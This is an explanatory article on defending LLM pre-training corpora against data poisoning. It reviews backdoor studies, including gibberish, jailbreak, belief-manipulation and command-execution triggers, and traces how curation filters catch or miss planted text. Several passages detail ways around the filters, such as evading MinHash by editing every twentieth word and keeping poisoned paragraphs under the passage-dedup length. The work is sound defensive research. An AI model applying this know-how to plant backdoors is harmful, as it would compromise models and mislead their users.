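# Defending pre-training data against poisoning by curation and screening

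## What is pre-training poisoning, and how little of it is enough?

Pre-training data poisoning is an attack on a language model through the text it learns from. An attacker writes documents meant to teach the model something and gets them into the training data. The attacker can do this by publishing the documents, without breaking into the developer's systems. A developer can try to catch the effects later, in the finished model or in its behavior once people use it, but the earliest defense is to find the planted documents and remove them before training starts.

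### From web page to model

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the pre-training corpus, a body of text that comes mostly from the web and can contain trillions of tokens. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences between answers, and safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

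Crawlers download web pages, and then the developer, or whoever compiled the dataset the developer uses, extracts the text, filters it, removes duplicates, scores what remains for quality and mixes the sources in chosen proportions. These routine steps are together called curation. An outsider can add text before any of these steps by setting up a website, posting on Reddit, editing Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it, or buying an expired domain whose pages a dataset already lists. Someone with more access can add text later, for instance to a ready-made dataset that others download. A pre-training corpus can contain a trillion tokens, too many for people to check by hand. Post-training data is harder to poison because developers keep much of it private and do check it by hand.

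A poisoned document is one that an attacker has placed in the training data to make the model learn something the attacker wants. Often this is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

### What attackers want

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models from scratch to test four poisoning attacks. In the denial-of-service attack, a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. A website owner could put the trigger on their pages to spoil any answer that draws on them. In context extraction, the trigger makes the model repeat everything in its prompt, including confidential instructions or private information. In jailbreaking, it makes the model comply with harmful requests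 that safety training taught it to refuse. Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The poisoned documents bias the model towards, for example, one brand of printer or a false claim about which river is longer, and this affects every user who asks about the subject.

Zhang and colleagues wrote nearly all their poison as imitation chats, with any trigger in the user's message and the unwanted behaviour in the assistant's reply. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added the aim of making the model download a script from the attacker's server and execute it when it encounters a trigger. This aim matters more now that models run commands on people's computers. One version of the trigger is a string of odd punctuation that the attacker has to slip into something the model reads. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn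 up on a target's machine without further effort from the attacker.

### Three attackers

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both assume roughly this attacker, who can write anything, up to some budget, but does not know the model's design or post-training and cannot choose where the documents fall in the training order.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-placed outsider, who knows roughly how developers scrape the web and posts harmful text where they are likely to find it. This attacker can also tailor the text to the developers' filters. Other outsiders may easily learn enough to do the same, since several open projects publish their curation recipes in detail.

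An insider can edit the data directly, even after curation. The insider might be an employee or someone who has gained control of a dataset before it reaches the developer.

In practice, the three differ mostly in inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final corpus. If an attacker publishes *N* documents and each has inclusion probability *p*, about *pN* of them reach the corpus. *p* is close to 1 for the insider and smaller for the outsider, who usually cannot measure it. Most poisoning experiments put the documents straight into the corpus, so their document counts correspond to *pN*, not *N*.

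### Shares and counts

Until late 2025, researchers mostly expressed the amount of poison an attacker could add as a share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and found that three of their four attacks (all but jailbreaking) left a measurable effect after post-training. Denial of service still worked at 0.001%. Poisoning 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus takes a billion tokens, and a larger corpus takes proportionally more. If attacks need a fixed share of the corpus, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on more clean text, which dilutes any one attacker's poison.

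The experiment could not test that view, however, because Zhang and colleagues trained every model, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on the same 100 billion tokens. A given share of poison therefore always meant the same amount, and it was impossible to tell whether the share or the amount mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes it as the largest study of data poisoning to date. The researchers pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal"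 ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of computing power. The 13B model was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. This gave 24 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

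The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens are, so it is higher for text that is closer to noise. The output was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

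The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600M model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. This roughly twentyfold drop in the poisoned share made no visible difference to the attack.

Anthropic's published curves show the poisoning starting to take effect between a fifth and a quarter of the way through training in the models given 500 poisoned documents, and around halfway in most of those given 250. By then, the models had trained on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, except for the smallest model in the 250-document runs, where the number was nearer 190. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents ended before reaching those numbers.

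### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the corpus, an attacker would have to write ten times as much to poison a corpus ten times larger, so growth alone would give developers some protection. That protection disappears if the backdoor needs only a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks even get easier with scale, because a larger corpus takes in more of the web and so offers more places to plant the same few hundred documents.

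Larger models seem to learn faster from few examples, which could help cancel the effect of the extra clean text. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further, on a small dataset) 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, and the larger ones generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, except in the Gemma-2 family. But faster learning can't be the full explanation, because the same number of poisoned documents worked on the 600M and 2B models in the pre-training study when the researchers varied the clean text fourfold without changing model size.

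Souly and colleagues got similar results in smaller experiments with Pythia, an open model of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway and the end all learned the backdoor after the same four batches of poison, so earlier training on clean text gave no resistance. Packing many poisoned examples into a single batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poison, but they have not confirmed this.

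In fine-tuning they could fit a curve. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to obey harmful requests on a trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) followed

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset. Solve this for β at any fixed success rate, and *n* enters only through the logarithm of its logarithm: going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four poisoned examples to what the attacker needs. Other formulas would fit the same points, as Souly and colleagues warn, so the exact form deserves little trust. The flatness is the robust part.

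A plausible reason for these results, which none of the experiments isolates, is that clean text almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Even so, the Pythia backdoor slowly faded when the researchers stopped the poison and continued training on clean data alone. An attacker whose documents are scattered throughout the corpus mostly avoids this, because the model keeps seeing new ones until near the end of training.

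Anthropic plays down how much the finding helps attackers. It argues that their main difficulty has been getting any text into the corpus, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer. This seems only partly right, because 250 short pages on different sites are much easier to miss than a single page with hundreds of millions of tokens of poison.

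### What the number 250 does not cover

The study tested simple backdoors that made models produce gibberish or switch languages. The researchers chose these because they are easy to learn and easy to measure during pre-training, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoored code or for getting around safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the study makes a data-stealing backdoor in a frontier model more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents would install it. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The models also did not go through realistic post-training, and a small simulated version of it removed most of the German-switching backdoor.

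For defences that work on the data, the most important gap is that the poisoned documents went directly into the corpus without any curation. A page that ends in several hundred random tokens is among the easiest kinds of poison to spot. Zhang and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter may catch denial-of-service documents, but they expect documents for context extraction and belief manipulation to get through most filters. The figure of 250 is therefore the number of poisoned documents that must reach the corpus, and it doesn't tell us how many an attacker would have to publish.

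### Replications and disputes in 2026

None of the later experiments described here repeats the 72-model sweep, but several test parts of the claim.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the count of poisoned examples decided the outcome, but its threshold was much higher. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4B model tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the behavior the attacker wants to teach.

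Hu and colleagues found similar, tentative evidence for pre-training. At 0.1% poison, after full post-training, their 4B agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts that contained the file-path trigger. In a single run with the odd-punctuation trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. That backdoor barely worked, even with ten times as many documents as sufficed for gibberish (though, judging by the poisoning rate, about the same number of tokens). The two studies measure different things at different stages, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that 250 documents shouldn't be cited as enough for a remote-control backdoor.

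The real counter-example comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on innocuous-looking answers from another model instructed to love a particular target, such as Catholicism. The share of poisoned examples mattered in this attack, since a dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. In its basic form the attack has no trigger and shifts a general attitude, so every clean example may compete with the poison in a way that it cannot when the poisoned behaviour depends on a rare string. If so, dilution might offer some protection against belief manipulation in pre-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

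Dilution also helps against poisoning that only degrades a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text grows roughly as a power of ε, the fraction of pre-training tokens that is corrupt. They did not test for backdoors. Because damage to general quality depends on the corrupt fraction, a developer who monitors only general quality will not notice 250 poisoned documents.

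### What a defence on the data has to achieve

Assuming the count of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works, the defender needs to keep *sN* below the threshold for the behaviour in question, where *N* is the number of poisoned documents that reach the defences and *s* is the fraction that survives. For the gibberish backdoor, that threshold is between 100 and 250 documents.

The recall a screen needs depends on *N*. If an attacker places exactly 250 poisoned documents, a screen with 60% recall (it catches 60% of the poison) leaves 100, and attacks with 100 failed in every run. If the attacker places 10,000, the same screen leaves 4,000, and the defender needs 99% recall to get down to 100. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must have near-perfect recall. That is true against an attacker who can publish cheaply and in bulk, but too strict against one who can place only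 a few hundred pages.

A screen can easily raise its recall by discarding more text, so it must also limit how much clean text is lost. Suppose the 13B model's 260 billion tokens came in 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A screen that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag 260,000 of them to find at most 250 poisoned ones. No team is going to read that many by hand. A team could delete them all unread and probably never notice the loss, unless they made up most of the corpus's text on some subject or in some small language.

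## What does ordinary data curation remove?

Developers curate web text to train better models, and the filters' designers were not thinking about attackers. But a pipeline that discards nearly 99% of its input documents is bound to discard some poison too.

Commercial developers rarely publish how they curate their data, so the detailed evidence comes from open projects. The fullest recent account is *Olmo 3* (2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI describes Dolma 3, the corpus used to train its Olmo 3 models. Two older corpora, FineWeb and DCLM, are useful for comparison. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at Hugging Face describe FineWeb in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) present DCLM in *DataComp-LM* as part of a testbed for comparing curation methods.

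All three take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly releases snapshots of the web. Dolma 3 started with 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. The table tracks those documents through the pipeline, with shares calculated from Dolma 3's published counts.

| Stage in Dolma 3 | Removed, of documents reaching the stage | Left, of the original documents |
|---|---|---|
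| URL blocklist | 1% | 99% |
| Length rules | 41% | 59% |
| Symbol rules | 38% | 37% |
| Repetition rules | 34% | 24% |
| Line clean-up | 12% | 21% |
| English check | 11% | 19% |
| Sentence rules | 19% | 15% |
| Exact duplicates | 67% | 5.1% |
| Near-duplicates | 23% | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | 1% (but 14% of the text) | 3.8% |
| Quality and mixing | 67% | 1.2% |

DCLM is about as selective. It keeps 3.8 trillion tokens out of 240 trillion, or 1.6%.

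The 1.2% figure describes an average crawled document, which is often very short, garbled or a copy of another one. We can't infer much from it about a poisoned document, because an attacker can write one to pass curation. For example, suppose an attacker runs a website with a 1,000-word guide to setting up a home server. The guide is original and competent, but one 40-word paragraph contains the poison.

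### Address and text extraction

The first filter checks only the page's address. Dolma 3 drops pages whose addresses contain words from lists aimed at spam and adult content, and FineWeb uses a blocklist of adult sites. Such filters would stop an attacker who reused a known spam domain, but probably not one who used a new domain, an expired domain with a clean history, or a page on Reddit or Wikipedia.

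Next, a program extracts the readable text from the page's HTML and discards menus, buttons and other boilerplate. Dolma 3 and DCLM use a tool called Resiliparse, while FineWeb uses Trafilatura. Li and colleagues found that the two tools led to similarly good models and chose Resiliparse because it runs eight times faster. This step may remove poison in a navigation menu. Text that appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts will also be missing, because Common Crawl stores the HTML as the server first sends it (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). The extractor is supposed to keep the body of an article, so our 40-word paragraph remains.

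### Counting rules and the language check

Simple counting rules remove most of the documents that Dolma 3 discards. These rules drop documents that are very short or very long, contain too few letters and digits, or are repetitive. The pipeline then deletes individual lines that are mostly numbers or contain stock phrases such as "items in cart". A later rule discards any document that has fewer than five sentences or in which at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for instance because they have many capitalised words.

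FineWeb's rules are similar. Three that Penedo and colleagues developed themselves discard a document if

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these three remove about 22% of the tokens that reach them.

Such rules would catch a page that repeats a trigger hundreds of times or consists mainly of odd punctuation. The five-sentence minimum would catch a page containing only a one-line question and a short poisoned answer. Anthropic remarked that an attacker with one guaranteed page could make it longer, but the length limit restricts how far this can go. An attacker can still get around all of these rules by surrounding the poison with ordinary prose. Adding forty words of normal sentences to the home-server guide hardly changes any of these counts.

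The language check uses fastText, a small, fast text classifier, to estimate the probability that a document is in English. Dolma 3 and FineWeb both require a probability of at least 0.65. This removes poison written in other languages. It may also remove documents that switch to German halfway through, which is roughly what an attacker would write to teach the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied. It probably removes many pages of random tokens too, since a tokenizer's vocabulary is full of word fragments and pieces of code. A developer who wants German text in the training data would keep the German poison.

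### Copies and near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. Curation software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Dolma 3 eventually applies this to its whole web corpus, so an attacker who posts the same page on 10,000 sites ends up with only one copy in the corpus.

Near-copies are harder to find, because comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long. The usual solution is MinHash, which reduces each document to a short signature. In FineWeb, the software hashes every run of five consecutive words in a document (its 5-grams) with 112 hash functions, and keeps the smallest value from each function as the signature. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two combined. For a good hash function, the chance that both documents have the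 same smallest value is also *s*.

The software then divides the 112 values into *b* = 14 bands of *r* = 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability $s^r$, so the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

At a similarity of 0.75, $s^8$ is about 0.10. The chance that all 14 bands disagree is then about $0.90^{14} = 0.23$, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. Dolma 3 uses 26 bands of 11, which gives a sharper cutoff:

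| Similarity *s* | Match probability, FineWeb | Match probability, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 99% |

Small edits lower the similarity quickly, because every changed word alters five 5-grams. If an attacker copies a 1,000-word page and changes every twentieth word, about 250 of its 1,000 5-grams change. The two versions then share 750 of 1,250 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.6, and FineWeb would match them only about a fifth of the time. FineWeb also chains its matches, so two documents that both match a third count as duplicates even if they don't match each other. A large family of variants can therefore shrink more than the table suggests. Dolma 3 instead rechecks the similarities within each cluster and removes false matches, which helps variants like these survive.

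Other design choices, made for reasons unrelated to poisoning, also affect how many copies remain. The Dolma 3 team ran MinHash separately on 32 portions of the corpus, so 32 near-copies of a document could survive, one in each portion. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each of its 96 snapshots, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, but this deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In a 2013 snapshot, models trained on the remaining text were worse than models trained on the deleted text. The team went back to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

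Dolma 3's deduplication keeps the most recently crawled page in each cluster of near-copies. In principle, an attacker could exploit this by copying a good page, changing one paragraph and waiting for the copy to be crawled. If the altered copy is the newest and similar enough to match the original, deduplication keeps the copy and removes the original.

A final pass looks for passages repeated across otherwise different documents. In Dolma 3, the passages must be identical and at least 500 bytes long, roughly 80 words of English. Our 40-word paragraph is too short to be caught, even if the attacker pastes it into hundreds of different guides. The original *Dolma* (2024) pipeline might have caught it, because its last step removed duplicate paragraphs.

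Deduplication hinders attacks that rely on mass copying, but attackers don't need copies. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents each contained different random tokens. An attacker who wants fluent poisoned text can have a language model write each document separately.

### Perplexity

A perplexity filter is the obvious tool against gibberish. A language model assigns a probability to each token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a document with *N* tokens is

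$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter keeps documents whose perplexity under a language model is below some limit. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been guessing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. CC-100, an older corpus, was filtered this way using a small model trained on Wikipedia.

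Because perplexity is averaged over the whole document, a short run of random tokens has little effect on a long page. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and random tokens have one of 50,000, which is about the size of a typical vocabulary. A document with 200 ordinary tokens followed by 600 random ones has a perplexity of about 7,000, and any sensible limit would exclude it. If the attacker instead adds 20 random tokens to the home-server guide, which is about 1,300 tokens long, its perplexity rises only from 20 to about 22.5, and plenty of harmless pages score higher. A fluently written false claim can leave the perplexity unchanged.

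Neither FineWeb nor Dolma 3 lists a perplexity filter among the steps for its web text. Li and colleagues tested one for DCLM and got better results from a trained classifier. So whether gibberish survives in these corpora depends on filters that measure something other than perplexity.

### The quality classifier

To train a quality classifier, developers collect examples of text they want more of and examples of ordinary web text. For Dolma 3, the positive examples came from OpenHermes-2.5 (synthetic data for training assistants), ELI5 (questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations), UltraChat (chatbot dialogues) and WildChat (logs of real conversations with ChatGPT). The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of web text that had already passed basic filters.

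The classifier is again a fastText model. It learns a vector $v_i$ for each word or short sequence of words, averages the vectors of all *n* such features in a document, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i + c\right)$$

Here *w* and *c* are learned weights and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vectors and weights so that positive examples score high and negative ones score low. The Dolma 3 team then ranked the documents within each topic and dropped the bottom 40%. DCLM instead applied a single cutoff to all the scores.

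Li and colleagues found that a crude classifier, which uses only words and pairs of adjacent words and so ignores almost all word order, beat the other classifiers they tried, provided they chose the training examples well. A 7B model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied between 35% and 44% when only the filtering model changed. Human ratings of quality were of little use for finding good training text.

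A page of random tokens would probably score poorly. But the home-server guide's score is an average in which the 40 poisoned words count for only about 4%, so they would have to be very unlike good text to lower the score much.

Many of the positive examples used to train the Dolma 3 classifier are conversations with an assistant, the form that Zhang and colleagues gave nearly all their poison. The classifier may therefore rank such poison above an ordinary web page, though this is an inference from the training data and the effect may be small. Graf and colleagues consider explicit "user" and "assistant" labels easy to filter. A developer could write a rule to do so, but it would be a new rule, and it would remove text of a kind the classifier was trained to prefer.

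Filters that define quality differently remove different pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model to imitate those ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The filter favours pages on education and history over pages on business, entertainment and travel. It would probably remove a false claim about printer brands on a shopping page, but it might well keep the same claim in a school-style explanation of how printers work.

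Cost is one reason these filters are so simple. All of Dolma 3's rule-based filtering, including the language check, cost about $11,300 in computing, or about $1 per 22 million documents. Applying the FineWeb-Edu classifier to 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 processors, even though the classifier is tiny compared with modern language models.

### Mixing and repetition

Filtering leaves more web text than the developer needs, so the developer must then decide how much of each kind to use. The Dolma 3 team divided its web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. It trained many small models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict the best mixture, which contained a much higher proportion of science, mathematics and software than the web does. A poisoned page about software is therefore more likely to reach the model than one of the same quality on a topic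 that the team cut back.

Within each topic, the team repeated the better documents. If *x* is a document's quality percentile, from 0 to 1, the average number of times it appears is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0.4 \\ C\,(x-0.4)^p\, e^{\lambda (x-0.4)} & x \geq 0.4 \end{cases}$$

The team chose *C*, *p* and λ separately for each topic so that the topic supplied the intended number of tokens and the best 5% of its documents appeared no more than seven times on average.

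Repeating documents from the top level of a topic helps an attacker who writes well. If 36 poisoned documents reach that level and each is repeated seven times, the model trains on poison 252 times. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 came from distinct documents, so repeated ones may have less effect. Still, to measure a model's exposure, a developer should count both how many poisoned documents survive and how often the model trains on them.

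About a quarter of Dolma 3's tokens come from sources other than the general web crawl. The team filtered these sources separately and repeated the GitHub code about three times. For academic PDFs, it used a language model, Gemma 3, to check the first page of each for private information, and a smaller model to identify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. Together these checks removed 4.9% of about 156 million PDFs. It is therefore already practical to run a language model on part of each document in a large collection. However, these checks were designed to find private documents such as bank statements, and a check for poison that covered only the same opening text would miss anything later in the document.

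### Rewriting by a model

After the main pre-training run, the Olmo 3 team trained its models on another 100 billion tokens of especially useful text, a stage it calls midtraining. Language models wrote much of this text, often by rewriting human sources. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, another model wrote comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and a third rewrote mathematical web pages.

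Rewriting is good at removing strange strings, because a model that restates a page is unlikely to reproduce 500 random tokens. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from denial-of-service and instruction-repetition texts, but kept about two-thirds of the claims in belief-manipulation texts. This is to be expected, since rewriting is meant to preserve what a text claims.

Rewriting can make the problem of false claims worse. A dubious statement in a Reddit comment may become a quiz question with the false answer marked as correct. Rewriting removes the awkward style that might have raised suspicion, and the link to the comment is lost unless the developer keeps a record. The rewriting model could also pass on poison of its own, as the answering model did in Draganov and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but midtraining may not work the same way.

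### How developers choose their filters

The teams that built these corpora chose filters mainly by training small models with and without them and comparing benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models for this purpose. To find new rules, they calculated over 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, derived 16 candidate rules from the differences, and kept the three that raised scores most. They rejected an older rule against lines without final punctuation because it removed around 30% of all tokens. The Dolma 3 team tested a published set of sentence rules in the same way and kept only two.

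A team that selects filters by benchmark score would probably reject one that removed only poisoned documents, even if it caught them all, because removing 250 documents from a corpus of billions would not improve the score. More recent work has similar goals. *CuraWeb* (2026), for example, is about jointly optimising the quality, redundancy and diversity of web-scale pre-training data.

Graf and colleagues point out that current filters also work on whole documents and were not designed to detect text that someone has inserted into them. There are exceptions, such as Dolma 3, which deletes individual lines and passages that are full of numbers, match stock phrases or appear more than once. The poisoned paragraph in the home-server guide meets none of these criteria.

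## How much poison gets through ordinary curation?

An attacker who runs a whole website can make every page good enough to pass curation. Adding a few sentences to other people's pages, for instance in a comment under an article, is less work, but the attacker can't control the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how often text added this way reaches a pre-training corpus.

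### Following a comment through the filters

HalfLife breaks the inclusion probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a crawled page. P(captured) is the chance that the added text then appears in the extractor's plain-text output, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters. The researchers measured each factor only on pages that had passed the previous stage, so multiplying them does not assume that the stages are independent.

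They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and searched the HTML for signs of comment software, which they found on 3.4% of the pages. Working only on the saved copies and posting nothing on real sites, they replaced the existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's text extractor and filters.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left, per million crawled pages |
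|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English checks | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain passes about 0.13% of the crawl (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Adding a deduplication step made no difference, but a sample this small probably contains few of the duplicates it would find in the full corpus.

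The filters remove most of the poisoned pages for reasons that have little to do with the poison. With natural comments, 7.2% of the pages pass, compared with 5.5% with poisoned ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score the page as a whole, so whether a 37-word comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. This may also be why survival did not rise significantly when a language model reworded the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had got through.

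### What the attacker has to post

If each attempt has inclusion probability *p*, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus needs about *n*/*p* attempts. For the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, this gives

$$\frac{n}{p} = \frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

The figure of 190,000 counts all crawled pages, including the 96.6% that have no comments. An attacker can use a program to find the pages with comments, and then needs only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, successful comments.

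In other respects, the 0.13% figure probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Some pages with comment software don't let strangers post. In a separate, larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the same share applies here, an attacker without accounts would have to look through about 850,000 pages to find enough places for the 6,300 comments. Some of those sites will also have spam filters or moderators that a saved copy doesn't show. And every page in the sample had already been crawled, whereas a real attacker's comment would be collected only if a crawler returned after it was posted.

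About 240 poisoned pages in the sample survived all the filters, which puts the sampling error at roughly 13% either way. A much larger uncertainty is that the filters all came from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter quite differently. An attacker who studied a published corpus and chose pages like those already in it might also get a larger share of pages through than average, but nobody has measured how much larger.

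The calculation also combines numbers from two kinds of poison. The 250 documents each contained hundreds of random tokens, while the survival rate comes from short, fluent comments. Graf and colleagues' training experiments set the amount of poison as a share of tokens, so they don't give a document count to compare with the 250. We therefore don't know whether 250 surviving comments would teach a model anything.

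Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of the corpus left after curation has discarded most of the crawl. The comparison also assumes that an attacker comments on every crawled page that has comments.

### Adverts and rewriting

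Adverts can also put text on other people's pages, but they fail at the capture stage. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the same snapshot. None contained a text advert, and about 93% were empty placeholders, because an advertising network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most slots filled, but usually with an isolated frame whose contents don't appear in the page's text. The little text they could extract consisted of automatic topic links and stray code. P(captured) is therefore practically zero, and buying more adverts doesn't change that. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page themselves.

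If a developer has a language model rewrite the pages, the poison has to survive that too. Graf and colleagues tested this on the four attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used in pre-training. For each attack, they took 257 to 310 poisoned documents that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o mini to rephrase them one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

| Attack | What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
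|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Context extraction | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaking | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | The planted claim | 65.3% |

An attacker who needs a rare trigger to survive rewriting would have to get about fifteen times as many documents to that stage. An attacker planting a claim would need only about 50% more. The jailbreaking documents mostly lost the trigger and kept the harmful answer, so they could no longer teach the backdoor. They might still teach the model to answer harmful requests in general, which ordinary testing is more likely to notice. Rewriting helps only if the model trains on the rewritten text instead of the original, and Olmo 3 trained on ordinary web pages first.

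Two fine-tuning studies tested rewriting as a deliberate defence. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), the attacked models complied, on average, with at least 68% of harmful requests containing the trigger when they had no defence. On three of the models, rewriting the data before training worked much better than CleanGen, a defence applied after training. Draganov and colleagues tested paraphrasing, among other defences, against their own fine-tuning attack, which has no trigger string for a paraphrase to delete. They present the attack as able to survive defences applied to the data.

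### Text that site owners feed to crawlers

Some website owners who object to AI training already serve crawlers text meant to waste their time or spoil the data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the output of two crawler traps, which generate endless mazes of linked pages, and of a poisoning service, which generates text and code that read normally but contain errors. Three annotators checked 322 of the service's documents and found at least one error in 68% of them. The researchers ran all this output, along with genuine text for comparison, through reconstructions of the FineWeb, DCLM and C4 pipelines (C4 is an older web corpus).

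| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Crawler traps | 0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

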